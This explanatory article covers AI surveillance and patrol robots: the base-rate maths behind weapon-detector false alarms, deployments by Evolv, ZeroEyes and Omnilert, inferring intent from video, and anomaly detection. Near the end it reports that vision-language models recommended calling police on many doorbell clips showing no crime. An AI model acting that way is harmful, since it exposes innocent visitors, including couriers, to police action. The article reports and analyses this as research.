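On an average night there would be 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 people with a drawn weapon, and the robot would catch 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 of them. It would also raise a false alarm for about 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 people. Only about 0.19 ÷ 10.19 = 1.9% of alerts would be correct. The guard would get one correct alert roughly every five nights, along with more than 50 false ones.

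Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Case | Correct alerts a night | False alarms a night | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.19 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Recall of 100% | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.05% | 0.19 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 person in 100 has a drawn weapon | 19 | 9.9 | 66% |
| ARGUS's reported error rates | 0.19 | 82 | 0.2% |

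A detector that never missed a weapon would hardly increase the share of alerts that are correct. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would help much more, but most alerts would still be wrong. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, roughly the same as the base rate.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the rate is per person or per picture. If the robot took 20 pictures of each person and raised a false alarm for 0.5% of the pictures, it would produce about 200 false alarms a night instead of 10, unless the tracking software merged some of them.

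Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring a weapon to appear in several frames before the system raises an alert, as the 2026 surveillance system does. This works best against brief errors, such as a flash of reflected light, because an umbrella that looks like a rifle in one frame will probably still look like one a quarter of a second later. Mistakes in two frames are therefore not independent. If they were, requiring both frames would cut a 0.5% false-alarm rate to 0.0025%, or one false alarm every 20 nights. Unlike a fixed camera, a robot can also drive closer, and halving the distance doubles the number of pixels along the barrel. A human reviewer can remove more false alarms if the review works.

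Even with 1.9% precision, the detector could be useful. An alert raises the chance that a given person has a drawn weapon from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 54, which gives a guard good reason to look at a picture, but not to point a gun at someone.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners for schools, hospitals and stadiums. The scanners are useful for checking the calculation because staff can count everyone who passes through, although they aren't cameras or robots. Evolv markets them as using AI to tell weapons from harmless belongings, but they detect only metallic objects, according to a government complaint quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

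New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in 2024. Police made 2,749 scans and counted 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. CBS News reported that they found no guns but recovered 12 knives. If each knife set off one alert, 12 of 130 alerts were correct, or about 9%.

This false-alarm rate is more than eight times the one in the invented example, yet the share of correct alerts is about five times higher. That is because knives, found in 1 of every 229 subway scans, were much more common than drawn weapons are in the example. None of the alerts turned up a gun.

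Finding no guns does little to show whether the scanners can detect them. If 1 in 10,000 riders carried a gun, a perfect scanner would have had about a three in four chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The police statement also left out how many riders refused a search, and someone with a gun would have had a good reason to refuse.

An earlier pilot of the scanners at Jacobi Hospital had an 85% false-positive rate for firearms, according to amNewYork. That figure and the subway's 4.29% probably measure different things. The hospital's figure is most likely the share of alerts that were wrong, since a scanner that stopped 85% of unarmed visitors would be unusable. The same measure for the subway would be 91%. Buyers who see a "false-positive rate" in a brochure should ask what it is a percentage of.

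In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, accused Evolv of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. It alleged that scanners in schools had missed weapons while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab a classmate. School officials responded by raising the sensitivity, which, like lowering a confidence threshold, means accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer weapons. This led to a 50% false-alarm rate, presumably meaning that the scanner stopped half of the students.

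Evolv added a more sensitive setting in 2023 to find more knives. It told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase, and that schools might need extra staff. The company settled the case, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and let some schools cancel their contracts.

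More recently, officials told a Baltimore city committee that Evolv scanners in 27 of the city's public high schools handle about 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% set off an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. A school official said they seemed to be working as a deterrent, but any such effect requires the school system to search thousands of bags a day.

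The Los Angeles transit agency tested scanners at four rail stations between April and August 2025 and found one unloaded firearm and an average of two to six bladed objects per shift, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The agency screened between 404 and 711 passengers per shift at each station, so about 0.3% to 1.5% of them had a blade, a range that includes the New York rate. The share of alerts that were correct can't be calculated without a count of false alarms.

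### Cameras that look for guns

Camera-based gun detection is closer to what a patrol robot does. Software from companies such as ZeroEyes and Omnilert searches footage from existing security cameras for visible guns and sends suspicious images to people to check. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, including fakes, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that researchers don't yet know how well they work in the real world.

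A camera can detect a gun only when the gun is in view. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's gun detection system was running. The company said he had not brandished the gun in view of a camera running the software. Even a perfect view might have given little warning, because he fired ten shots in 17 seconds. If someone keeps a weapon hidden until they use it, a detector that finds 95% of drawn weapons has almost no time to help.

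Chicago's transit agency began a $200,000 trial of ZeroEyes in 2024. The company had already failed to launch in Philadelphia, its home city, but the agency said its cameras were better equipped for the software, The Trace (2024) reported. The trial covered 250 cameras on station platforms and led to ten gun detections and six arrests, according to Security Today's *CTA expanding gun-detecting camera surveillance program*. The system raised no alert about a shooting that killed four people on a train rather than a platform. The agency then approved a $1.2 million expansion to 1,500 cameras. The ten detections are evidence that the system can find real guns, but its precision depends on how many other alerts it raised.

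Navy Pier, a Chicago tourist attraction, had 45 ZeroEyes alerts in roughly the first eight months of 2024. None led to a security problem, according to CBS News' *Head of security at Navy Pier says AI gun detection*. The pier's security director considered the system a success because his team could check every alert. One alert every five or six days is manageable, but ZeroEyes' analysts review images before passing them on, so the count is weak evidence of how often the software alone is wrong.

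The largest set of results comes from Baltimore County's school district, which is separate from the city's. Omnilert's software searches footage from 9,500 school cameras there. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. One false alert led police to draw their guns on a student who had been holding a bag of crisps.

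The share of alerts that need police differs from precision. A toy gun in a school play, or a police officer's own pistol, could set off an alert that is a reasonable detection but needs no police response. The result is still close to what the base-rate calculation predicts. The number of false alarms per camera must also be low. Even 9,000 alerts would be fewer than one per camera in over two years, and almost none of them would have needed a police response.

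ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false alarms, Jacobs points out in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. Its software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the school locked down even though the company's analysts check images first. A Pennsylvania high school has switched off a different detector, Wi-AI, which it had agreed to help train. The detector kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

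## Telling intent from accident

As a crowd leaves a concert hall, a patrol robot near the exit films a man's arm hitting a guard in the face. The man may have thrown a punch, he may have flung out his arm after someone knocked him off balance, or he may be having an epileptic seizure. Software could correctly detect contact between the two people in all three cases, but the guard's colleagues also need to know what caused it. They might reasonably restrain a man who is throwing punches, but restraining someone during a seizure can injure them.

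### What criminal law means by intent

Criminal law draws finer distinctions than the everyday "on purpose" and "by accident". The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, sets out four states of mind.

| State of mind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person wants to bring about the result | He swings at the guard to hurt him |
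| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result, even if he doesn't want it | He barges through a narrow gate that the guard is blocking, sure that his elbow will hit him |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway | He dances with his arms flying, having noticed the guard beside him |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk, but a reasonable person would have noticed it | He dances with his arms flying and hasn't noticed the guard |

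The dancer could make the same movement in the last two cases. A camera might show his face turned towards the guard, but people often fail to notice what is in front of them. Negligence also depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed, a standard that a court has to apply.

A seizure falls outside all four, because the code doesn't treat a convulsion as a voluntary act. If someone shoves a man into the guard, the man who was shoved has usually committed no crime either.

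These differences can greatly affect a prison sentence. Rob Owen, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds* that the law has traditionally separated degrees of homicide partly by how intentional the killing was. One factor he mentions is whether the person went to the place intending to kill or formed the intent during the act. The best evidence of that might be a message sent the day before, which a camera at the scene could not have recorded.

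Judges and juries have no direct record of what someone wanted or was aware of, so they infer it from what the person did and said. Sensors don't record it either, but that doesn't by itself rule out a machine judging intent. A judgement of intent depends on how strongly the available evidence favours one explanation over the others.

### How far footage can shift the odds

Bayes' theorem is a rule for revising the probability of an explanation when new evidence comes in. It combines the prior, which is the explanation's probability before the evidence, with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under that explanation than under its rival.

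Suppose that 10% of the arms that hit guards at similar events are deliberate blows and the other 90% are stumbles, leaving seizures aside. The footage shows a fast, straight swing, which is three times as likely in a blow as in a stumble. The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds of a blow after the footage = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 : 9) × 3 = 1 : 3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%, and counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 contacts, 100 would be blows and 900 would be stumbles. If 60% of the blows and 20% of the stumbles involved a fast, straight swing, there would be 240 such contacts, of which 60, or 25%, would be blows. The other 180 would be stumbles, so a stumble is three times as likely as a blow even when the footage looks like a punch.

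If the swing were equally likely in a blow and a stumble, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 10%. A sharper camera that only gave a clearer view of the swing wouldn't help, but a wider shot might if it showed someone shoving the man from behind.

Strong conclusions need much stronger evidence than this. Raising the probability of a blow from 10% to 50% would require footage that is nine times as likely to occur with a blow as with a stumble. Raising it from 10% to 90% would require footage that is 81 times as likely.

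The prior probability that such a contact is a blow matters just as much, like the base rate for weapon alerts. On a packed railway platform, where only 1% of such contacts are blows, the same footage would raise the probability to about 3%. Outside a match between rival fans, where perhaps half are blows, the footage would raise it to 75%.

Evidence from outside the clip can move the odds further. Suppose the man had shouted a threat at the guard a minute earlier, and such threats are 20 times as common before blows as before stumbles. The odds of a blow would rise from 1:3 to 20:3, a probability of about 87%. Multiplying like this works only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given that the movement was a blow or given that it was a stumble. A second camera filming the same swing from the same side adds very little, and watching the clip again adds nothing unless the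 viewer spots something new.

### Labels that nobody can check

Researchers need correctly labelled clips to replace the invented numbers above with real estimates of how often blows and stumbles look alike, and to train software to tell them apart. When annotators disagree about whether a man meant to hit the guard, there is no object that someone could recover to settle the matter, as there may be when they disagree about whether he is holding a gun.

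A man who threw a punch has a good reason to say he tripped, so his own account is weak evidence of what he intended. A conviction is better evidence, though it still rests on what a jury inferred. Researchers could hire actors and tell some to punch and others to stumble. They would then know what each actor was trying to do, but a performed stumble may not look much like a real one.

Most researchers rely on annotators instead, and annotators can agree closely on what happened. For *A3Bench*, Baker, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected 2,683 short clips, most of them showing aggression, and had annotators label the aggressor, the victim and any bystanders. A second person checked a sample and disagreed with the first about who had attacked whom in fewer than 5% of cases. But the team settled those disagreements by working out who initiated the action and who received it. Under that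 rule, the man in the crowd would be the "aggressor" whether he punched or tripped, unless the annotators had already decided that the contact wasn't aggressive.

Researchers can also get good agreement by removing the hard cases. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, built a test of 8,000 questions about real videos, including questions about people's goals. Three annotators who checked a sample of 1,000 questions had an agreement score of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers had told annotators to reject questions that called for guesses about private mental states or ambiguous intentions. That rule is sensible for a fair test, but it would probably exclude a question about the arm in the crowd.

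Agreement is lower on IntentQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about why people in videos do what they do. *IntentVLM* (2026) reports that people chose the labelled answer only 78.49% of the time. Some of them were probably careless and some of the labels are probably wrong, but nobody can find out how much of the disagreement comes from each by watching the videos more closely.

Software trained on annotators' labels of whether an act was deliberate learns what the annotators think a deliberate act looks like. If they share a mistaken idea, they will agree with each other, the software will learn the mistake, and a test that uses the same annotators' labels will count the software's resulting errors as correct.

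### What software can infer from video

Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, made an early attempt to teach software to tell intended from unintended action. They gathered 20,338 clips from YouTube compilations of "fails", such as a person who tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea. For each clip, three online workers marked the moment when the action stopped being intentional. A fourth worker then marked the test clips to provide a human baseline.

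The fourth worker's mark fell within one second of an earlier worker's mark in 88.0% of clips. The best model scored 75.9%. Always guessing the same typical moment would have scored 53.1%, because failures tend to happen near the middle of a clip. With a stricter limit of a quarter of a second, the human score fell to 62.1% and the model's to 46.7%.

In another task, the model had to sort one-second video clips into intentional action, unintentional action and the transition between them. It got 64.0% right, compared with 33.3% by chance. It classed about 28% of the intentional clips as unintentional and about 23% of the unintentional clips as intentional. Accidents caused by the surroundings, such as slipping on ice, were among the hardest for it to classify. It did better in scenes with several people, probably because their interactions are easier to see.

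These scores don't show that the model could identify a punch. Every clip came from a compilation of failures, and Epstein and colleagues removed clips in which most workers saw no failure, so the model only had to find when things went wrong. None of the clips needed to contain a successful attack. The 88.0% measures agreement between workers, who could all have been wrong about what someone meant.

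*Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) added labels for both what each person was trying to do and what they did by accident, such as trying to hit a ball but falling on their face. *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities* (2024) reported that AI models that interpret video often invented details when they had to explain why an action had gone wrong.

*Black Swan* (2024) used 1,655 of the original test clips to check whether models could explain an unexpected event and revise their explanations. Given only the start and end of a clip and three possible explanations of the middle, GPT-4o picked the right one 65.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for people. Models also saw whole clips and had to confirm or reject an earlier guess about what had happened. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 92.0% for people. A guard's supervisor faces a similar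 task after assuming that the man threw a punch and then noticing a puddle under his feet.

#### Newer models

In the most detailed recent comparison, Gu and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or video in words. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57.26% of the questions correctly. Eleven people who answered the same 8,000 questions averaged 90.62%, and the lowest scored 84.81%.

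Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.53% on questions about actions and intentions, its second-best result in six categories. When two raters sorted 300 mistakes by three models, the largest group, about 29%, were failures to track where or when something happened, while only about 7% were failures to connect an action with its goal. This suggests that better tracking would fix many errors that look like failures to understand people. But the questions were about goals visible in the video, and Gu and colleagues warn against using the test to infer people's internal states. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

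Body movement alone can reveal a lot about what someone is trying to do. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, used clips in which a person appears only as moving dots at the joints, with no scene, face or objects. Two people and six models, including GPT-5, chose between three descriptions of each clip. The people got more than 93% right. On the questions about intention, the models scored between 27% and 48%, where guessing would score 33%. The models were at a disadvantage because they received only eight small consecutive frames from each clip, about a quarter of a second of movement at 30 frames a second. Two people are also too few for a reliable human average.

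Some models can detect a fight but confuse the roles of the people in it. Baker and colleagues asked 17 models who had done what to whom, and all of them scored below 50%. The models often misidentified victims or bystanders as aggressors and tended to pick whoever was most visually prominent. At the concert hall, such a model might report that a guard in a bright jacket had attacked the man.

Software may also recognise misconduct more readily than mistakes. *iSafetyBench* (2025) tested eight models on videos of industrial sites. Accuracy was 55% to 65% in the category that included security incidents and intentional misconduct, but below 30% in one that included human error. The misconduct tended to have more distinctive visual signs. If the same were true of a guard robot, the robot would be better at recognising attacks than accidents that resemble them.

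More recent models have narrowed some gaps with people. *EgoActionBench* (2026) tested how well models could describe in detail what people were doing in first-person video. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.6, GPT-5.6 Sol 55.6 and a human expert 83.0. The researchers used Astra to help annotate the test, which could have favoured it, although human reviewers checked the annotations against the videos. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) tested judgements of whether possible actions would be proper in a given situation. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.5 and people averaged 86.9. Neither test measured the ability to tell whether somebody had acted deliberately.

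*EgoIntent* (2026) stopped each clip before its outcome was visible and asked 15 models what the person was trying to do, why, and what would come next. It found that models could score well on intent without properly following the order of events. For the man in the crowd, that order could be decisive, because a shove would explain his arm movement only if it came first.

None of these tests pairs deliberate blows with accidental ones that look the same. A robot's owner would need such a test, with separate error rates for attacks and accidents, before relying on software to tell them apart. *ActionLens* (2026), a test of whether models can match actions to the right people and moments, explicitly warns against using benchmark scores to judge whether a model is suitable for surveillance.

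### When people misread an act

People did better than software in most of these comparisons, but their judgements of intent can change with how an act is shown to them. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 participants. The experiments used surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in professional American football. Participants who watched in slow motion were more likely to think the action was intentional than those who watched at normal speed.

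Slow motion made actions seem more intentional, partly because viewers felt that the person had more time to act. The effect persisted even when viewers knew how much time had really passed, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. In four further experiments with 2,737 participants, seeing the video at both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, according to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016). WTTW reports that prosecutors in one case had argued that jurors couldn't be biased because they had seen the video at both speeds.

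The eight experiments had plenty of participants, but they came from the same three researchers, so independent replications would make the result more secure. In the University of Lincoln's *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, vision researchers report some related evidence from their own experiments. People adapted to altered playback speeds after about 30 seconds of viewing, which changed how fast later clips seemed. The researchers recommend watching slow-motion footage as briefly as possible and avoiding repeats. They studied perceived speed and did not test whether people judged intent differently.

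Slow motion might still reveal that somebody pushed the man just before his arm moved, which would be new evidence. But slowing the footage doesn't change how long he had to think, so a reviewer could reasonably use slow motion to look for a push and then return to normal speed to judge what the man meant.

#### Race and the decision to shoot

In February 1999, four plain-clothes police officers in New York ordered Amadou Diallo, an unarmed 22-year-old West African immigrant, not to move. When he reached into his pocket, the officers believed he was reaching for a gun and fired 41 shots, killing him.

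For *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) designed a video game to test whether people's race affects the decision to shoot them. Photographs of Black and white men appeared against backgrounds such as parks and stations. Each man held either a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet or a phone, and players had to press "shoot" or "don't shoot" quickly. Half of the men of each race were armed, so race did not predict who had a gun. Players lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

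In the first study, 40 students, nearly all of them white, had 850 milliseconds to respond. They shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds faster than armed white men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. These differences were tiny, and errors were rare. When the second study gave players less time, more of the differences appeared as errors.

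| Errors per 20 decisions, second study | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed man | 2.40 | 3.29 |
| Failed to shoot an armed man | 2.46 | 1.48 |
| All errors, per 40 decisions | 4.86 | 4.77 |

The totals are almost the same, so players were about equally accurate for both groups, but the mix of mistakes differed. Players acted as though they had set a lower threshold for seeing a gun in a Black man's hand, so they missed fewer guns and shot more unarmed men. Overall accuracy alone would not have revealed this bias.

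A third study replicated the first. The size of the bias varied with how strongly players thought the wider culture stereotyped Black people as violent, but not with their own prejudice. The fourth study found similar levels of bias among Black and white members of the public. *Stereotypic Vision*, a later paper by Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues from the same research group, reported that players rapidly took in information about a gun when a Black man held it, and about a harmless object when a white man did. *Police Officer's Dilemma*, the laboratory's own page at the University of Colorado Boulder, calls the overall evidence "robust".

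The error rates come from students pressing buttons in a game, so they shouldn't be applied to armed police. The game also mainly tests how well people recognise objects. Two older experiments that Correll and colleagues review are closer to testing how people judge intent. In one, from 1976, people saw the same light push as more violent when a Black person did it. In the other, from 1980, schoolboys looked at drawings of ambiguous incidents, such as two boys bumping into each other in a hallway, and thought the behaviour meaner and more threatening when the researchers had shaded the boy's skin to look Black. Black and white schoolboys showed a similar bias.

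The hallway experiment illustrates why agreement between annotators isn't enough to show that a label is correct. If most annotators saw a Black man's stumble as a shove, they could agree on the label and still be wrong. Baker and colleagues had their annotators describe people by clothing rather than race, but the annotators could still see the people in the videos, so race could have influenced how they classed an ambiguous push.

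### Asking, waiting and hearing an explanation

A person at the scene can gather evidence that a fixed clip doesn't contain. A guard who asks "Are you all right?" may get an apology, a threat or no answer. An apology such as "Sorry, I tripped" doesn't prove much on its own. If 90% of people who stumbled would say this, and so would 60% of people who threw a punch, hearing it would lower the probability of a punch from 25% to about 18%. A detailed explanation is more useful because the guard can check it, for example by looking for a puddle or talking to the friend who supposedly pushed the person.

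Waiting can help as well. A man who has stumbled will usually steady himself, while an attacker may swing again. Someone having a seizure may fall or keep jerking and may not respond to a question. A few more seconds of movement could therefore separate three explanations that looked identical when the arm made contact. The guard may take a second punch while waiting, but a robot several metres away and the person supervising it don't face that danger.

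A robot can wait and ask a question aloud, but interpreting the reply is harder because the explanation may be one that nobody anticipated. Perhaps the man hit the guard on purpose, to push him out of the way of a falling loudspeaker. Software that correctly classed the contact as deliberate would still have misunderstood it. A guard could hear the man's explanation, look up at the broken bracket and understand that the man was protecting him. None of the video tests above measures whether software can do this, since the models could not question anyone in the clips.

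A remote reviewer who receives only the clip loses much of this advantage. They can't question anyone, they may replay the swing in slow motion, and the man's race may influence them. If the alert is headed "assault", they may also give too much weight to the robot's description. An alert that reads "man's arm hit guard, man now on the ground" would describe what the software detected without implying intent.

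## Reading context: who may be there and what is normal

At 1 a.m. a patrol robot films a woman climbing through a ground-floor window of a block of flats. She is clearly trying to get inside. A guard should call the police if she has no right to be there, but could help her if she lives there and has lost her keys. The footage might be identical in both cases, and the tenancy agreement that would distinguish them is kept elsewhere.

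### The same picture, opposite responses

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) gives an invented example in which a group is playing airsoft, a game where people shoot at each other with replica guns, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports trespassers, and a police officer sends in a drone ahead of human officers. The drone's camera picks up a woman firing a rifle at a man, and the drone shoots her with a Taser.

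The drone's software may have correctly detected a woman, an object shaped like a rifle, and a man in her line of fire, but it had no information that the two were playing a game. People make this mistake too. Colledanchise mentions three police officers in Sweden who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and another officer who fired towards an autistic man, believing the man had taken his therapist hostage.

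Orders raise a similar problem. Suppose a robot tells a man to stop and he keeps walking with his back to it. He might be refusing, or he might be deaf. Repeating the order more loudly wouldn't help a deaf man, and the robot's log would then show two refusals. Hangzhou's traffic robots report a rider to the police after three ignored reminders, and a deaf cyclist could easily miss all three.

### Which facts are missing, and what could supply them

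| Missing fact | A database | A sensor | A question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the woman live in the flat? | Yes, if the residents' list is up to date | Only by matching her face or key fob to the list | "Which flat is yours?", if someone can check the answer |
| May the players use the building? | Yes, if somebody recorded a booking | No | The owner would know |
| Is the rifle a replica? | No | Sometimes, from close up | The players can explain, but an officer would want to check |
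| Did the man agree to be shot at? | No | Partly, if he laughs and carries on playing | He can say so |
| Did the man hear the order? | No | A microphone can measure the noise around him, but not his hearing | A written sign or a gesture in front of him would test it |
| Is this normal here at this hour? | Partly, from a rota or events calendar | Partly, from past footage | Regular staff would often know |

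Databases are best at settling who has permission to be somewhere, but only for people someone has added to them. A residents' list would miss a guest, or a plumber the landlord called an hour ago. It might also clear a violent former partner who is still on the lease but under a court order to stay away.

A correct record can also lack the information that matters. The bystander in the airsoft example reported trespassing, and a search for a booking might have confirmed it, but the search would not have given the drone any information about whether the guns were harmless.

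To use a list, the robot must first identify the person. The robot that San Antonio's airport tried and rejected struggled to scan badges, one of the simplest ways to link a person to a record. Facial recognition would spare people from carrying a badge, but Marcu and colleagues' interviewees objected more to this kind of surveillance.

A guard can ask questions to learn facts that nobody has recorded, such as the agreement between two players. But a burglar can also say "I live here", so an answer is much more useful if the guard can check it, for instance by ringing a neighbour's bell.

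### How anomaly detection works

Some normal activity at a site, such as a baker's regular 4 a.m. arrival, never appears in any record. Software can instead learn from footage what usually happens there and report anything unusual. Engineers call this anomaly detection, and a simple version has three steps.

1. Engineers train a neural network on ordinary footage. The network compresses each piece of footage into a short code and tries to rebuild the footage from that code. It gets good at rebuilding whatever it has met often, such as an empty corridor.
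2. In use, the software compares new footage with the network's rebuilt version. The difference is the anomaly score. An empty corridor should score close to zero, while a person climbing through a window should score higher because the network has had no practice at rebuilding one.
3. The system sends an alert when the score passes a threshold that a person has set.

Nobody can film every harmless thing that might happen at a site, so this method can raise many false alarms. Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, tried to reduce them by also training on examples of trouble. They collected a dataset, UCF-Crime, of 1,900 security-camera videos totalling 128 hours. Half the videos contain at least one of 13 kinds of event, including burglary, fighting and road accidents.

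Marking the exact moment of each event would have taken too long, so the training labels recorded only whether a video had an event somewhere in it. The software divided each video into 32 segments and gave each segment a score from 0 to 1. During training it compared a video that had an event with one that didn't, using only the highest-scoring segment of each:

loss = max(0, 1 − highest score in the video with an event + highest score in the normal video)

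If the two highest scores were 0.6 and 0.5, the loss would be 0.9. Training lowers the loss by pushing the first score up and the second down. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would reduce it to 0.1. The highest-scoring segment of a normal video is the harmless moment that looks most like trouble, so the method concentrates on the most likely false alarms. Two smaller terms in the full formula favour scores that are high only briefly and change smoothly from one segment to the next, because most events are short.

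Given one random frame from an event and one from ordinary footage, the new method's trained network would score the event frame higher about 75% of the time. A rebuilding method trained only on normal footage would do so 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On normal videos, the new method's false-alarm rate was 1.9%, compared with 27.2% for the rebuilding method. If 1.9% is a share of viewing time, an uneventful day would still include about 27 minutes of false alarms.

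One of those false alarms came from people gathering in a street to watch a relay race. The network also missed a burglar entering an office through a window, because the scene was too dark. Sultani and colleagues also tested whether two other networks could identify the kind of event in a video. The better one was right 28.4% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing among the 13 kinds.

Later methods have improved on these scores, and researchers still use the collection, as in *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026). But a perfect score on UCF-Crime would only mean that software matched the collection's labels for what counts as an anomaly.

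### Unusual acts and wrongful acts

A simple anomaly score measures how much something differs from the training footage. Whether an act is wrong depends on rules, permission and harm, which the score doesn't measure.

Some older test collections count harmless events as anomalies. One that Sultani and colleagues review shows people on a walkway, and its anomalies include cyclists, skaters and a wheelchair. Software that flags the wheelchair has done its task correctly, since wheelchairs were rare in that footage, but a robot that sent a guard after every wheelchair user would be useless and insulting. Even UCF-Crime, which Sultani and colleagues designed around public safety, counts an arrest as an anomaly, although most arrests are lawful.

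Wrongful acts can also be routine. If one passenger in ten jumps the barrier at a station, ordinary footage will include fare dodging. If an employee takes a box from the stockroom at the end of every shift, software trained on footage of those shifts would learn to treat the theft as normal. Software that keeps updating its baseline could do the same even if the thefts began after it was installed.

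Unusual behaviour and wrongdoing overlap enough to make anomaly detection useful. Few people smash shop windows, and most who do are doing something wrong. But people can be unusual in so many harmless ways that harmless anomalies will normally outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a robot passes 10,000 people in a week and flags the most unusual 1%. If only two people did anything wrong and the robot flagged both, 98 of its 100 alerts would be about people who did nothing wrong.

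Place and time matter as well. Sultani and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can be normal under some conditions and anomalous under others. When they built the UCF-Crime dataset, they discarded prank videos and any in which the anomaly wasn't clear. This was a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it probably removed scenes like the airsoft game. Good results on UCF-Crime are therefore weak evidence that software could handle such scenes.

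### Asking a video-language model what is abnormal

With a vision-language model, a site's owner can instead describe in words what the software should look for. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on two collections of surveillance footage, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. The researchers cut the footage into clips of one to three seconds and told the model to answer 1 for an anomaly and 0 for normal behaviour.

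The general instructions defined an anomaly as something out of the ordinary, unexpected or unsafe, which does not distinguish rare events from dangerous ones. A second version of each instruction added a list of events to look for, such as fighting and theft. The table shows the results for the instruction that did best on each collection.

| Footage | Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
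| ShanghaiTech | General | 100% | 4.5% |
| ShanghaiTech | With a list of events | 81% | 53% |
| CHAD | General | 93% | 2.1% |
| CHAD | With a list of events | 90% | 34% |

Without a list of the events that count as anomalies, the model classed almost everything as normal. The list raised recall more than tenfold in both collections, so the model could apparently recognise many of the events but didn't class them as anomalies unless they were listed. That is encouraging, because a site's owner can write such a list in a minute. Even with the list, the model missed nearly half of the anomalous clips in one collection and two thirds in the other.

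More detailed video and instructions didn't reliably improve scores. Scores were lower on CHAD than on ShanghaiTech, even though CHAD's video is sharper, and the longest instructions often did worse than medium ones. Longer clips mostly helped on ShanghaiTech but made little difference on CHAD. Precision would be lower at a real site if trouble were rarer there than in the test footage.

Yao and colleagues tested only Flash Lite, a lightweight model from 2025, on the footage, so their results are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. On RobotEQ-Video, which tests judgements of whether actions would be proper in a given situation, GPT-5.6 Luna came within about seven points of the human score. Newer models may therefore encode a good deal about how people normally behave, although that test didn't involve monitoring a camera.

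### Three models and the doorbell clips

In 2024, Jain and colleagues tested models on Ring clips without giving them a list of events to look for. Each model received up to ten still frames from a clip with one person in it, and answered two questions three times each. The researchers began both questions by telling the model that the frames showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home".

The word "unfamiliar" would be false if the person were a locked-out owner, and the frames don't show whether that is the case. Jain and colleagues didn't test a version without the word, so its effect on the answers is unknown.

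In one clip, the annotators saw a visitor waiting at a front door. When asked whether a crime was happening, GPT-4 answered no and described someone reading papers. When asked whether to call the police, it answered yes and described someone going through what looked like another person's mail. The answers alone could be consistent, since a cautious homeowner might call the police without being sure of a crime. The descriptions are harder to reconcile because the frames were the same.

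Among clips with no annotated crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. On those figures, about half of Gemini's recommendations to call the police and nearly three fifths of Claude's were for these clips. These shares would probably be higher with a real doorbell camera, where crimes are rarer than in the test clips.

Gemini was also about 32 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police when a person came to the door and left at once than when the person waited. This increase was similar to the one for a vehicle break-in. Some of those people may have been running away, but couriers also routinely leave quickly.

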